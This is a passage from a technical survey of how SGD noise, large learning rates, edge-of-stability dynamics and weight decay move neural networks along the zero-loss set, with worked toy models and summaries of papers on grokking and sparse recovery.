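An overparameterized network can usually fit fixed label errors, so they sustain minibatch noise only where the same input appears with conflicting targets, as in the doubled data set of Blanc and colleagues. Even there, the two errors cancel in any batch that contains both copies of an example.

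**Data augmentation** alters the inputs at random, for example by cropping or mirroring images. If only a few alterations are possible, it amounts to adding examples, and the noise vanishes once the network fits those too. If the alterations vary continuously, the network may be unable to fit them all.

In that case augmentation can resemble dropout more than label noise. Suppose each step adds independent noise with mean 0 and a small variance σ² to each input of the two-feature model. This adds ½σ²(w1² + w2²) to the average loss. On the ellipse, that term is lowest at w = (0.4, 0.8). The model would move there on the faster time scale and predict 0.4 on (1, 0), compared with 1 under dropout and 2 under label noise.

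The remaining cause is a learning rate so large that SGD cannot settle at the solution.

### Minima that SGD cannot settle at

Training rarely lands exactly on a solution, so it matters whether a small displacement from it shrinks or grows. Near a zero-loss solution, a step on example i multiplies the displacement by the matrix I − ηgᵢgᵢᵀ. If the displacement grows on average, SGD leaves the solution, even though the noise there is zero. A solution is called *linearly stable* if small displacements from it die out.

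SGD can move away from a solution to which full-batch gradient descent would converge. Suppose a model has one parameter and two training examples, the learning rate η is 1.5, and the average curvature of the two examples' losses is 1. Each full-batch step multiplies the displacement from the solution by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so gradient descent converges. If both examples have curvature 1, SGD with batches of one does the same. If the curvatures are 2 and 0, drawing the first example multiplies the displacement by 1 − 1.5 × 2 = −2, and drawing the second leaves it unchanged, so the distance from the solution doubles about every second step.

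For an average curvature a, a variance s² of the curvature between examples, and batches of B examples drawn independently, the mean squared displacement shrinks if

(1 − ηa)² + η²s²/B < 1.

The first term becomes too large if the minimum is too sharp, and the second if the sharpness varies too much across examples. Small batches make the condition stricter. With full batches, the second term disappears and the condition becomes a < 2/η, the limit associated with the edge of stability.

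Wu, Ma and E studied the stability of minima under SGD in 2018, and Wu, Wang and Su continued this work in 2022. According to Aladrah and colleagues, the 2022 paper connected the alignment between noise and curvature to limits on how sharp a minimum SGD can reach under the squared loss.

Stability can rule out solutions, but it does not rank the rest. In the two-feature model, the curvature along the ellipse ranges from 8 to 16. With η = 0.01 the stability limit is 200, so every solution is stable. With η = 0.15 the limit is 13.3, which rules out solutions with w1 below about 0.67. At this learning rate, a model that settles at w1 = 0.7 stays there. Under label noise it would continue towards w1 = 2, because the drift moves down the slope of the sharpness. This drift occurs even when the learning rate is small enough that every solution is stable.

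The condition also does not determine where SGD goes after leaving an unstable minimum. Wojtowytsch's companion paper, *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II* (2021), studies this in a continuous-time toy model. Just above a critical learning rate, the model has a stationary distribution, in which the parameters keep moving but the fraction of time they spend in each region approaches a fixed value. This distribution concentrates near flat minima, although the measure of flatness differs from the one for noise of constant size. The toy model uses noise of equal strength in all directions, whereas real minibatch noise usually acts in only a few. The paper also proves convergence to the stationary distribution only under very restrictive conditions.

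### Large steps and sparse features

When the learning rate is above the stability limit, the loss can stay roughly constant above zero instead of diverging, while the parameters jump from one side of a valley to the other. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens to a network during such a plateau.

They proved that plateaus can occur in a model that predicts θ²x and has a perfect solution at θ = 1. If all inputs lie between a and b, the starting value lies between 0 and 1, and the learning rate lies between 1/a² and 1.25/b², then the loss stays between two positive bounds. After an initial phase, θ alternates between values above and below 1 from one step to the next. For inputs between 1 and 1.1, the permitted learning rates run from 1 to about 1.03, so the theorem establishes the effect only for a narrow range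 of learning rates.

Andriushchenko and colleagues then rewrote minibatch SGD as full-batch gradient descent with label noise. An SGD step on example i alone is the same as a full-batch step after replacing every other label with the network's current prediction, which makes those errors zero, and shifting label i so that its error is n times larger. These label changes average to zero over the random choice of i, and their variance is proportional to the loss. So if the loss stays on a plateau, the strength of the label noise stays roughly constant.

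The paper conjectures that this noise shrinks the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, except where fitting the data requires them. At a zero-loss solution, smaller derivatives mean lower sharpness, so the conjectured effect resembles the label-noise drift, but it occurs while the loss is well above zero. The network reaches the zero-loss set only after the learning rate falls, and by then the plateau has influenced which solution it will reach.

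They tested this in networks of increasing size, without weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) or any other explicit regularizer.

- **Diagonal linear network.** The data consisted of 80 examples with 200 input features, of which only 20 affected the target. One run used a small learning rate, and three used a large one for the first 10%, 30% or 50% of training. The loss settled at about 0.03 during the large steps. Longer plateaus gave a lower test loss and fewer nonzero coefficients.
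- **Two-layer ReLU network.** A network with 100 neurons learned the 12-point, one-dimensional task of Blanc and colleagues. The learning rate rose gradually and then dropped, either after 2% of training or after 50%. The longer plateau, at a loss of about 0.3, produced a simpler curve with fewer straight segments. At even larger learning rates, the network could no longer fit all the points.
- **Three-layer ReLU network.** A random network with two neurons in each hidden layer generated 50 examples, and a network with ten neurons in each layer learned them. After 10,000 steps all runs had the same training loss of 0.001, but those with longer plateaus had a lower test loss.
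- **Image classifiers.** A deep convolutional network called DenseNet learned three image collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet) with batches of 256. On CIFAR-100, without momentum or augmentation, the test error was about 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones.

In the image classifiers, the authors measured sparsity as the average fraction of a layer's neurons that were active on an input, counting neurons with nearly identical activity as one. Near the output, this fraction was typically 50–60% with small steps and 10–20% with large ones. The pattern was similar when they added momentum and standard augmentation.

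The experiments with diagonal linear networks also separate the effect of the noise from that of the large steps. Full-batch gradient descent with large steps generally did not find the sparsest solution, so jumping across a valley was not enough to find it. The evidence for the image classifiers is weaker. Sparsity and test error improved together, but according to the paper it is still unclear whether one causes the other on natural data. Changing the learning rate also alters more than the noise, so the comparison doesn't show that effective label noise caused the whole improvement.

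### Noise that drives training in circles

Persistent minibatch noise need not behave like label noise, because its covariance need not be proportional to the Hessian. Damian and colleagues analysed the more general case, in which the parameters fluctuate around a solution with some covariance S. These fluctuations push the parameters in the direction that lowers the sum of the second derivatives of the loss, weighted by S. Under label noise, the pushes at different points all reduce the same fixed quantity. In general, no such quantity exists because of the way S changes from point to point.

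They constructed an example in which minibatch SGD never settles. It has six parameters, x, y, z₁, z₂, z₃ and z₄, and 13 outputs that should all be zero:

- One output is x² + y² − 1, which keeps the point (x, y) close to a circle of radius 1.
- Eight outputs come in pairs such as (1 − y)z₁ − 1 and (1 − y)z₁ + 1. The two members of a pair can't both be zero, so the loss stays positive and the noise persists. Each pair acts like one output with label noise.
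- Four outputs, such as (1 − x)z₁, have no conflicting partner. They pull the z parameters back towards zero without adding noise of their own.

At (x, y) = (1, 0), the output (1 − x)z₁ is zero whatever z₁ is, so it does not hold z₁ back. The corresponding outputs do restrain z₂, z₃ and z₄. The fluctuations of z₁ push the model towards lower curvature in the z₁ direction. This curvature is proportional to (1 − x)² + 2(1 − y)², so y increases and the point moves around the circle towards (0, 1). There a different z parameter is free to fluctuate, and the direction of the push changes:

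| Position (x, y) | Parameter with no noise-free restraint | Resulting movement |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | z₁ | y increases |
| (0, 1) | z₄ | x decreases |
| (−1, 0) | z₂ | y decreases |
| (0, −1) | z₃ | x increases |

The model therefore keeps travelling anticlockwise. Damian and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation, where x followed a cosine curve and y a sine curve, but they did not prove it. Training can't be reducing any fixed quantity on average as the model moves around the circle, because a full circuit returns the model to where it started, and so returns the quantity to its starting value. The solution that training produces here depends on when training stops.

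The example rules out a general theorem that persistent minibatch noise always favours flat solutions, or solutions that minimise or maximise any other fixed quantity. Such a theorem needs an assumption about the noise covariance. The example is artificial, though, and doesn't show that ordinary networks cycle.

### Directions in which SGD stalls

Even persistent noise can fail to move a model if the loss is too flat. A direction is *degenerate* if the loss has zero curvature along it, as measured by the Hessian. Directions along the zero-loss set are always degenerate, but a direction leading off the set can be too, for example if the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance instead of the square.

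Two small models show the difference. In the first, the output is sz and the target is 0, so every point on the line z = 0 is a solution. The curvature across this line is s², so label noise moves the model towards s = 0, where the valley is wider. In the second model, the output is sz², and the line z = 0 again consists of solutions, but both derivatives of the output, z² and 2sz, are zero there. A random label error multiplies these derivatives, so it doesn't move the model. The valley still becomes wider as s approaches zero, but the sharpness is zero along the whole line, so it can't cause a drift.

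*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* reports simulations of this behaviour. Each model had one or two parameters and multiplied its input by a polynomial in those parameters. The targets included random errors, so the gradient noise did not automatically vanish at a minimum. In one two-parameter model, the loss had positive curvature across a line of minima, and the line led to a point that was degenerate in both directions. SGD zigzagged across the line and moved along it to that point, slowing as it approached. In a second model, the line was degenerate in both directions. SGD stalled near the line and stayed the same distance from the most degenerate point for the rest of the simulation, although no barrier stood in the way.

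The explanation given is that, in these models, the noise covariance near a minimum is proportional to the Hessian, the same property that makes label noise reduce sharpness. If the Hessian is zero, the noise disappears to leading order.

The stalled runs also behave differently from a Bayesian distribution over the parameters. Singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian models with degenerate minima, predicts that this distribution concentrates at the most degenerate minimum as the amount of data grows. It did so in the simulated model, but the SGD runs stayed spread out along the line, because SGD has to move from one parameter setting to another instead of weighing them all at once.

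These simulations don't show how often large networks stall in this way. Their models are linear in the input, unlike a ReLU network, and have at most two directions to move in. At a solution, a large network may have many degenerate directions but also some with positive curvature, and noise in those could keep it moving.

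## Can training move along the zero-loss set without noise?

Full-batch gradient descent computes each step from the whole training set, so it has no minibatch noise, yet the curvature of the loss can still fall during training. Weight decay, which practitioners often combine with SGD, also moves networks along the zero-loss set. A fall in curvature during ordinary training therefore doesn't by itself show that noise caused it.

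### Curvature that rises to a limit

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with full-batch gradient descent and tracked h₁, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Papers usually call h₁ the sharpness, but it can behave differently from the Hessian's trace.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. With their learning rate of η = 0.01, gradient descent becomes unstable when h₁ exceeds 2/η = 200. h₁ rose steadily to 200. The parameters then began to jump back and forth along the steepest direction by growing amounts, and after about 215 steps the training loss spiked. But training did not diverge. From then on h₁ hovered at or just above 200, and the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell in the long run. They named the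 initial rise *progressive sharpening* and the later regime the *edge of stability*, and found both across many architectures and tasks.

Progressive sharpening can be very large. In a VGG network (a standard image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, h₁ rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. The effect is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and its cause is still unknown.

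The learning rate alone can determine whether the eigenvalue h₁ rises or stays level. In one run, the researchers trained at η = 2/200 until h₁ settled near 200, then cut the learning rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The eigenvalue immediately started rising again and stopped near the new limit of 300. An experiment that lowers the learning rate late in training could therefore show rising curvature for reasons unrelated to noise.

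With the cross-entropy loss, h₁ typically drops at the end of training. In a two-class problem, the second derivative of this loss with respect to the output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. This derivative falls from 0.09 at p = 0.9 to 0.001 at p = 0.999, so the Hessian shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix built only from the derivatives of the outputs, kept rising while h₁ dropped.

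### Why training does not diverge

If the loss were exactly quadratic, the oscillations at the edge of stability would grow forever. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, traced the missing restraint to the third derivative of the loss. Let u be the steepest direction, and let x be the displacement along it from a reference point. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

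∇L + x h₁ u + ½x² ∇h₁,

with all derivatives taken at the reference point. As in the label-noise derivation, the middle term averages to zero, here because the parameters jump from one side of the valley to the other. The last term comes from the third derivative and keeps its sign. Each training step therefore includes a small step down the slope of h₁, with an effective step size of ½ηx².

This produces a feedback loop. If y is the amount by which h₁ exceeds 2/η, the two quantities change at each step as follows:

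x ← −(1 + ηy)x and y ← y + η(α − ½βx²).

Here α is the rate at which following the loss gradient raises h₁, and β is the squared length of ∇h₁. Progressive sharpening makes y positive, and the oscillation then grows. Once x² exceeds 2α/β, the curvature falls. When y becomes negative, the oscillation shrinks, and progressive sharpening then raises the curvature again. Damian, Nichani and Lee showed that a continuous version of these equations is equivalent to the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, whose populations also rise and fall in cycles.

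Label noise lowers curvature through the same third-derivative term. Damian, Nichani and Lee point out that the oscillations come from randomness in the SGD theory but from instability at the edge of stability.

Label noise acts on all the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian, so it reduces their sum. At the edge of stability, the parameters oscillate only in directions whose curvature is near 2/η, so the other eigenvalues can keep rising. The training setup also fixes the strength of label noise, whereas the oscillation at the edge of stability adjusts until it cancels progressive sharpening.

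### The average path

Tracking every oscillation is difficult, particularly when several eigenvalues have reached the limit and their oscillations interact. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore derived an equation for the average path, which they call the central flow. With one eigenvalue at the limit it is

dθ/dt = −η [∇L + ½σ² ∇h₁],

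where t counts steps and σ² is the variance of the oscillation. Only one value of σ² keeps h₁ exactly at 2/η, namely

σ² = 2 ⟨∇h₁, −∇L⟩ / |∇h₁|².

The brackets denote the inner product. Substituting this value removes the component of the loss gradient that would raise h₁. Gradient descent then lowers the loss as far as it can while keeping h₁ at or below 2/η. Damian, Nichani and Lee had already proved a similar result for a single eigenvalue at this limit.

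The derivation of the central flow is informal, but its predictions are accurate. In one test, a Vision Transformer (an image model that processes pictures in patches) was trained on part of CIFAR-10. The first eigenvalue reached the limit after about 2,900 steps and a second after about 3,600. Gradient descent stayed close to the central flow but moved far from the path it would have followed with infinitely small steps. The formula also predicted the measured variance of the oscillations.

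Two papers from 2026 developed the idea further. Berthier's *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* considers a steep valley whose floor has a gentle slope of order ε. Gradient descent oscillates from one step to the next, the curvature rises and falls over about 1/√ε steps, and movement along the floor takes about 1/ε steps. As ε shrinks, the path approaches the central flow. The derivation matches terms of the same order without bounding the error, and it assumes that the limiting path stays within the stable region, which fails in some artificial examples. *Edge Flow* uses a separate equation for the size of the oscillation, and this reproduces the overshoot of h₁ when it first reaches the limit, which the central flow smooths away. In experiments with a convolutional network, both models matched gradient descent closely on every measure.

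On the zero-loss set ∇L is zero, so the formula gives σ² = 0 and the central flow stops. The edge of stability can therefore influence which solution training reaches, but it causes no further movement once the data are fitted and the solution is stable. Label noise, by contrast, would keep moving the parameters.

### Oscillation around solutions that are too sharp

A network can also arrive near a zero-loss solution whose curvature, h₁, is above 2/η. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) studies this case for ordinary gradient descent. The parameters jump from one side of the zero-loss set to the other and drift along it towards smaller h₁. The first Lyapunov coefficient, computed from the third and fourth derivatives of the loss, determines whether the jumps settle at a finite size. If the coefficient is positive, the jumps settle, and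 they can die out once h₁ has fallen below 2/η.

Gan proved that gradient descent converges to the zero-loss set from any start close enough to a solution where h₁ equals 2/η. The proof assumes that, at this solution, the coefficient is positive, h₁ has a nonzero slope along the set, the largest eigenvalue is unique, and the curvature is positive in every direction off the set. Experiments suggest that the coefficient is positive in practical networks, but no theory explains why.

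In the two-feature model with η = 0.15, the limit is 13.3 and the curvature at w1 = 0.01 is 15.96. If the model starts near this point with a slight error and trains without noise, the error grows until it alternates between about +0.6 and −0.9. As before, each step raises the ratio u1²/u2 whichever sign the error has. At first w1 grows by about 10% every two steps. After roughly 150 steps it passes 0.67, the curvature drops below the limit, and the oscillation starts to die out. The model settles at about w1 = 0.7, where the curvature is 13.2.

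So the prediction on (1, 0) rises from 0.01 to 0.7 without noise. Label noise would move the model in the same direction, but further, until the prediction reached 2. The curvature ends just below the limit of 2/η, as it does in experiments on neural networks. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function with the same behaviour and rigorously explains why the final curvature is so close to 2/η.

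Noise-free movement can continue beyond this point if the algorithm is unable to take smaller steps. Arora, Li and Panigrahi (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning*, proved this for two modified algorithms:

- **Normalized gradient descent** divides the gradient by its length, so every step has length η. Near the zero-loss set it keeps overshooting, mainly along the steepest direction, and its average movement per step along the set is −¼η² P∇(log h₁).
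- **Gradient descent on √L** replaces the rounded floor of the valley with a sharp crease, so the gradient does not shrink to zero as the parameters approach it. Its average movement per step is −⅛η² P∇h₁.

Like label noise, both algorithms need about 1/η² steps to change the solution noticeably, but they can lead to a different solution. If one solution has curvatures 5 and 5 and another has 6 and 1, training with label noise moves toward the second because the sum of its curvatures is lower, while these algorithms move toward the first because its largest curvature is lower. The proofs occasionally add a random perturbation of order η¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁰⁰ for η = 0.01, but in experiments the movement occurred without it. Random noise is therefore unnecessary for a lasting drift, although these results do not apply to ordinary gradient descent with a constant learning rate on a smooth loss.

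### Weight decay

Weight decay subtracts a small fraction ηγ of every parameter at each step, where γ sets its strength. This is equivalent to adding ½γ|θ|² to the loss. On the zero-loss set the loss gradient is zero, so only weight decay moves the parameters. It pulls them towards zero, while the loss prevents them from moving far off the set. They therefore move along the set in the direction −Pθ, which reduces the norm |θ| as quickly as possible while keeping the data fitted. The training loss stays at order γ² instead of zero.

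*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proved that weight decay can cause this movement without noise. The proof covers gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in the limit where the weight decay strength γ approaches zero. The parameters first follow the path they would take without weight decay, until they reach a set of minima. After a time of order 1/γ, or about 1/(ηγ) training steps at learning rate η, they begin to drift along this set towards smaller norm. The theorem assumes a smooth loss, a smooth set of minima with positive curvature in every direction off it, and a path that stays bounded without weight decay. The last condition excludes classifiers that separate their training data perfectly, because their parameters would grow without limit.

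In the two-feature model, weight decay opposes label noise. The squared norm is w1 + w2, which equals 1 + w1/2 on the ellipse, so it is lowest at w = (0, 1), the sharpest solution. Each step of weight decay multiplies u1²/u2 by 1 − ηγ, and label noise multiplies it by about 1 + 4η²δ². Label noise therefore has the larger effect only if γ is below 4ηδ², which is 0.01 for η = 0.01 and δ = 0.5. With stronger weight decay, the model moves to the second feature and sharpness rises despite the label noise.

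### Grokking

Weight decay may explain *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data quickly but performs well on test data only much later. Power and colleagues introduced the term in 2022, when they used weight decay to train a small transformer on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number). The network's test accuracy stayed poor long after it had fitted the training examples, then rose to nearly 100%.

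According to Boursier and colleagues, a network with large initial weights can fit the data after those weights change only slightly, and the resulting solution often generalizes poorly. Weight decay then moves the network along the zero-loss set to a simpler solution with a smaller norm. They confirmed this on several synthetic regression tasks. Their theorem concerns only the parameters, so it does not guarantee that test error falls.

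*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) describes a linear model with three parameters that has to learn to add three numbers from one training example, the input (1, 1, 1) with target 3. The solutions that fit this example form the plane w1 + w2 + w3 = 3. From every starting point tested, training with weight decay first reached the plane and then moved straight to a point close to (1, 1, 1), the solution with the smallest norm, which adds correctly. If training reached the plane at (3, 0, 0), for example, the model would initially give 3 as the sum of 1, 2 and 4, and weight decay would gradually raise the answer to about 7.

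Label noise could not produce this improvement, because the sharpness has no slope along the plane. The derivatives of the training output are (1, 1, 1) everywhere on it, so the sharpness is always 3. Delayed generalization can therefore occur without any change in sharpness.

Weight decay is not the only cause of grokking. Boursier and colleagues cite several studies that observed it in classification without weight decay, and another that found the transition came later and was less abrupt without it. They also write that, as far as they know, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. But in Blanc and colleagues' matrix-recovery experiment, a regression task with label noise, test error also fell long after training error, so noise-driven drift can cause a similar delay.

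*Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) adopts the explanation that late training reduces the weight norm along the zero-loss set, and extends it to other optimizers. The extension requires only that each step leave a weight matrix with a squared norm of at most (1 − c)N + r, where N is the squared norm before the step, c is the effective rate of weight decay, and r bounds the growth caused by the task. SGD, AdamW, Muon and Lion all satisfy this under standard assumptions on the gradients. Repeated steps then bring the squared norm down to at most about r/c. This bound limits the size of the weights but does not determine their path along the set, so different optimizers may still reach different solutions.

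The causes leave different traces when the training settings change:

| Cause | Quantity that falls | Effect of halving the learning rate | Effect of doubling the batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Trace of the Hessian | Drift takes 4 times as many steps | Drift takes twice as many steps |
| Full-batch edge of stability | Largest eigenvalue, down to about 2/η | Limit doubles, so the eigenvalue can rise | Not applicable |
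| Weight decay | Norm of the parameters | Drift takes twice as many steps | No change |

These predictions hold when only one cause is active, but ordinary SGD is harder to interpret. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues note that h₁ does not level off at any fixed value under SGD, but that large learning rates and small batches keep it lower. Noise and instability could both contribute to that pattern.

### Normalization layers

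Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network to a standard size, so multiplying the weights before such a layer by a positive constant leaves the output unchanged. *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay* (Li, Wang and Yu, 2022) studies networks whose output stays the same when all the parameters are multiplied by the same positive constant. The loss of such a network depends only on the direction of its parameter vector.

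Weight decay then breaks the label-noise theory's basic assumption that there is a manifold of minima for the parameters to drift along. Halving all the weights leaves the original loss unchanged but reduces the penalty to a quarter, so shrinking the weights always lowers the penalized loss, which therefore has no minimum. The curvature of the original loss also quadruples each time the weights halve, so it grows without limit as they approach zero.

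In practice the weights do not shrink to zero, because gradient steps lengthen them. The gradient is perpendicular to θ, since moving along θ does not change the loss. By Pythagoras' theorem, a gradient step g therefore adds η²|g|² to the squared norm, while weight decay removes about 2ηγ|θ|². If noise dominates the gradient and its average squared length is s²/|θ|², the two effects balance when

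|θ|⁴ = ηs² / (2γ).

Only the direction of the parameters affects the output, and a step changes the direction less when the weights are large. The effective learning rate for the direction is η/|θ|², which equals √(2ηγ)/s at this balance. Replacing the nominal learning rate with the effective one in the label-noise theory's time scale of 1/η² steps gives a time scale of order 1/(ηγ). Ignoring constants, this is about 2,500 steps for Li, Wang and Yu's main experiment, which used η = 0.8 and γ = 0.0005.

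Dividing the learning rate by 10 now slows the movement about tenfold instead of a hundredfold, and stronger weight decay speeds it up. Without weight decay, the norm keeps growing, so the direction changes more and more slowly. Li, Wang and Yu proved that the limiting movement is then the same except that it is exponentially slower.

They also partly proved the *fast equilibrium conjecture*, which Li, Lyu and Arora proposed in 2020. It states that after about 1/(ηγ) steps, up to logarithmic factors, the probability of finding the network at each possible function no longer depends on the starting point. The proof assumes that the minima form a connected set and that the noise can push the parameters in every direction along it. The second assumption fails on an exact zero-loss set, where minibatch noise vanishes and label noise pushes only off the set. The theorem therefore describes random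 wandering among minima that do not fit every example exactly, and does not imply that the network settles at the flattest one.

Wang and Wang analysed the same conjecture in 2022, assuming that the minima are isolated points. They describe three phases: the loss falls for a time of about 1/√(ηγ), the parameters spread out around a minimum for about 1/(ηγ), and then they move between minima for an exponentially long time. Li, Wang and Yu object that the second phase could not improve generalization if the minimum were isolated, whereas their experiment suggests that this phase can improve it.

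Researchers trained a scale-invariant 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy, test accuracy and parameter norm all levelled off within about 100 epochs. From various points in the run, they then cut the learning rate to 0.001 and trained for another 1,000 epochs, so that the network approached a nearby minimum. Runs that branched off later reached clearly higher test accuracy. The network had therefore kept changing in a useful way while these measurements stayed level. The experiment does not identify which property of the solutions improved, so it cannot show that their sharpness fell.

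### Full-batch training that matches SGD

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained modern image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the full batch at every step, adding explicit regularization to replace SGD's implicit regularization. The networks performed about as well on test data as a strong, carefully tuned SGD baseline, which is evidence that noise isn't essential for choosing good solutions. Geiping and colleagues suggest that full-batch training may seem worse because it is harder to optimize, and because researchers have spent far more effort tuning small-batch training.

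The result shows that good test performance on this data set does not require noise. Noise may still affect ordinary SGD, since the full-batch networks needed an added regularizer to match its test accuracy. The two methods may also have found different functions despite their similar accuracy.

Later work on the edge of stability showed that full-batch gradient descent limits curvature by itself when its learning rate is large enough, so it is not a baseline without implicit regularization. Separating the effects of noise from those of finite step size would require a theory that covers both. Cohen, Damian and colleagues describe a central flow for stochastic training as an open problem. They note that existing equations for the average path of SGD apply only in limiting cases, such as a vanishing learning rate, and only when the loss is already near zero.

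## When does the drift lead to sparse or low-rank solutions?

Sharpness is a property of a network's parameters, so whether lower sharpness brings a simpler function depends on how the model builds the function from those parameters. In an ordinary linear model, such as the one that learned to add three numbers, every solution has the same sharpness, so label noise favours none of them. If the model multiplies parameters together, the derivative of its output with respect to one parameter depends on the others, so solutions can differ in sharpness.

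### From sharpness to sparse coefficients

The diagonal linear network that Li and colleagues analysed has d input features and gives feature j the coefficient wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ². On example i, the derivatives of the output with respect to uⱼ and vⱼ are 2xᵢⱼuⱼ and −2xᵢⱼvⱼ. Adding up their squares and averaging over the examples gives the sharpness at a zero-loss solution:

tr H = 4 Σⱼ hⱼ(uⱼ² + vⱼ²),

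where hⱼ is the average of xᵢⱼ² over the training examples. Many pairs of uⱼ and vⱼ produce the same coefficient. In the flattest pair one of the two is zero, and uⱼ² + vⱼ² then equals |wⱼ|. The lowest sharpness for a given set of coefficients is therefore 4 Σⱼ hⱼ|wⱼ|, a weighted sum of their absolute values.

Minimizing such a sum while fitting the data tends to produce a *sparse* solution, in which most coefficients are exactly zero. To see why, suppose no coefficient can be negative. The weighted sum is then a linear function, and the coefficients that fit the data form a flat region with corners. A linear function reaches its minimum over such a region at a corner, and a corner has at most n nonzero coefficients, however many features there are. A sum of squares need not reach its minimum at a corner. In the earlier data-augmentation example, its minimum used both features.

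### The weights decide which feature survives

In the two-feature model, h1 = 1 and h2 = 4, so the weighted sum is w1 + 4w2, which is lowest at w = (2, 0). The unweighted sum w1 + w2, which weight decay reduces, is lowest at w = (0, 1). Each solution has one nonzero coefficient, so a preference for sparsity alone does not determine which feature the model uses.

The weights hⱼ depend on the units of the features. If a feature's values become ten times larger, its coefficient can be ten times smaller, but hⱼ grows a hundredfold, so the term hⱼ|wⱼ| grows tenfold. Of two features that predict the target equally well, label noise therefore biases SGD toward the one with smaller values. Rescaling the features to the same average square removes this bias. In the two-feature model, it would make the sharpness the same everywhere on the zero-loss set.

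Noise-free training can also produce sparse solutions, but not necessarily the same ones. Gradient descent from very small, equal parameters approximately minimizes the unweighted sum, which is why the two-feature model reached the ellipse close to (0, 1) when its parameters started small and equal.

### Random multiplication shrinks a parameter

*Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) explains the preference for small coefficients with a random walk. At each step, a parameter is equally likely to grow or shrink by a fraction η. Its average over many runs stays constant, but one increase and one decrease together multiply the parameter by (1 + η)(1 − η) = 1 − η². With η = 0.1, a typical run shrinks to 0.7% of its starting value after 1,000 steps, while a few runs grow enough to keep the average constant. The smaller the parameter becomes, the less the noise moves it, so it rarely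 recovers. Gaussian noise of constant size has no such effect, because it moves small and large parameters equally.

In a diagonal linear network, label noise multiplies every parameter in this way, and the gradient restores the output. Near w = (0, 1) in the two-feature model, the random multiplications shrink u1 by a typical fraction of 2η²δ² per step and u2 by 8η²δ². To keep the output at 2, the gradient has to raise u2 by 8η²δ². It also raises u1 by 4η²δ², which is more than the noise shrinks it, so the first feature's weight grows.

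Near (2, 0), the gradient offsets only the shrinkage of u1, so it raises u2 by just 4η²δ², half of what the noise removes, and u2 decays to zero. In general, the noise shrinks a parameter in proportion to the square of its input, while the gradient counteracts this in proportion to the input itself, so the drift disfavors features with large inputs.

### Recovering a sparse function from few examples

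A preference for sparse solutions helps if the target function is itself sparse. Suppose only κ of d features affect the target. A learning method that can find these features may need far fewer than d examples.

HaoChen and colleagues proved such a result for a network with coefficients vⱼ², random Gaussian inputs, and true coefficients that are all 0 or 1. Given on the order of κ² examples, up to logarithmic factors, SGD with label noise recovers every parameter to any chosen accuracy with probability at least 0.9. The parameters all start at the same value τ, which can be any large number. The proof uses three learning rates. With the first, all parameters shrink to at most 1/d. With the second, the parameters whose true coefficients are 1 grow while the others keep shrinking. The third removes the remaining error.

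This theorem requires far stronger noise than normal training has, because δ must be at least of order τ²d². With 100 features, five of them relevant, and parameters that start at 1, the targets have a typical size of about 2, but the label errors must be around 10,000 (ignoring constants and logarithms). Noise of this size overwhelms the gradient in the first phase, so the parameters move far away from the zero-loss set instead of drifting along it.

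Li and colleagues showed that the slow drift is sufficient to recover the sparse function. Their theorem assumes random inputs, either Gaussian or ±1, which make the weights hⱼ equal or nearly so. The coefficients can be positive or negative and of any size, and SGD uses one constant learning rate. With order κ ln d examples, the fewest any method can use up to a constant factor, label-noise SGD recovers the function from almost every starting point, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of examples grows.

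The comparison case is noise-free gradient descent in the *kernel regime*, where the initial parameters are so large that tiny relative changes are enough to fit the data. The derivatives of the outputs then stay almost constant, and the network learns like a model that is linear in its parameters. In a diagonal linear network that starts with uⱼ = vⱼ at the same large value for every feature, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which generally uses all the features. With n Gaussian examples, the expected test loss of this solution is at least 1 − n/d times the loss from always predicting zero, so gradient descent needs on the order of d examples to achieve a low test loss.

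Suppose κ = 50 of d = 10,000 features matter. Ignoring constants, κ ln d is about 460 and κ² is 2,500. In the kernel regime, gradient descent with 460 examples would reduce the error by less than 5% compared with always predicting zero. Gradient descent can do much better with small initial parameters, so the advantage of label noise is that it works regardless of their size.

The hardest part of the proof was showing that the drift does not stop too early. It has stationary points wherever a coefficient is zero, including bad ones such as (0, 1) in the two-feature model. Li and colleagues ruled these out by constructing a quantity that would have to fall to minus infinity for the parameters to reach the bad point, but that increases over time whenever they are near it. In the two-feature model, ln w1 is such a quantity. Near (0, 1), it increases at a rate of about 4δ² in the time units of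 the limiting equation.

Like the limiting equation, the theorem applies to sufficiently small learning rates, but it gives no explicit values for the learning rate or the number of steps required. It also requires the ground truth to be sparse. If the second feature had generated the target in the two-feature model, label noise would have moved the model from the correct function to the wrong one.

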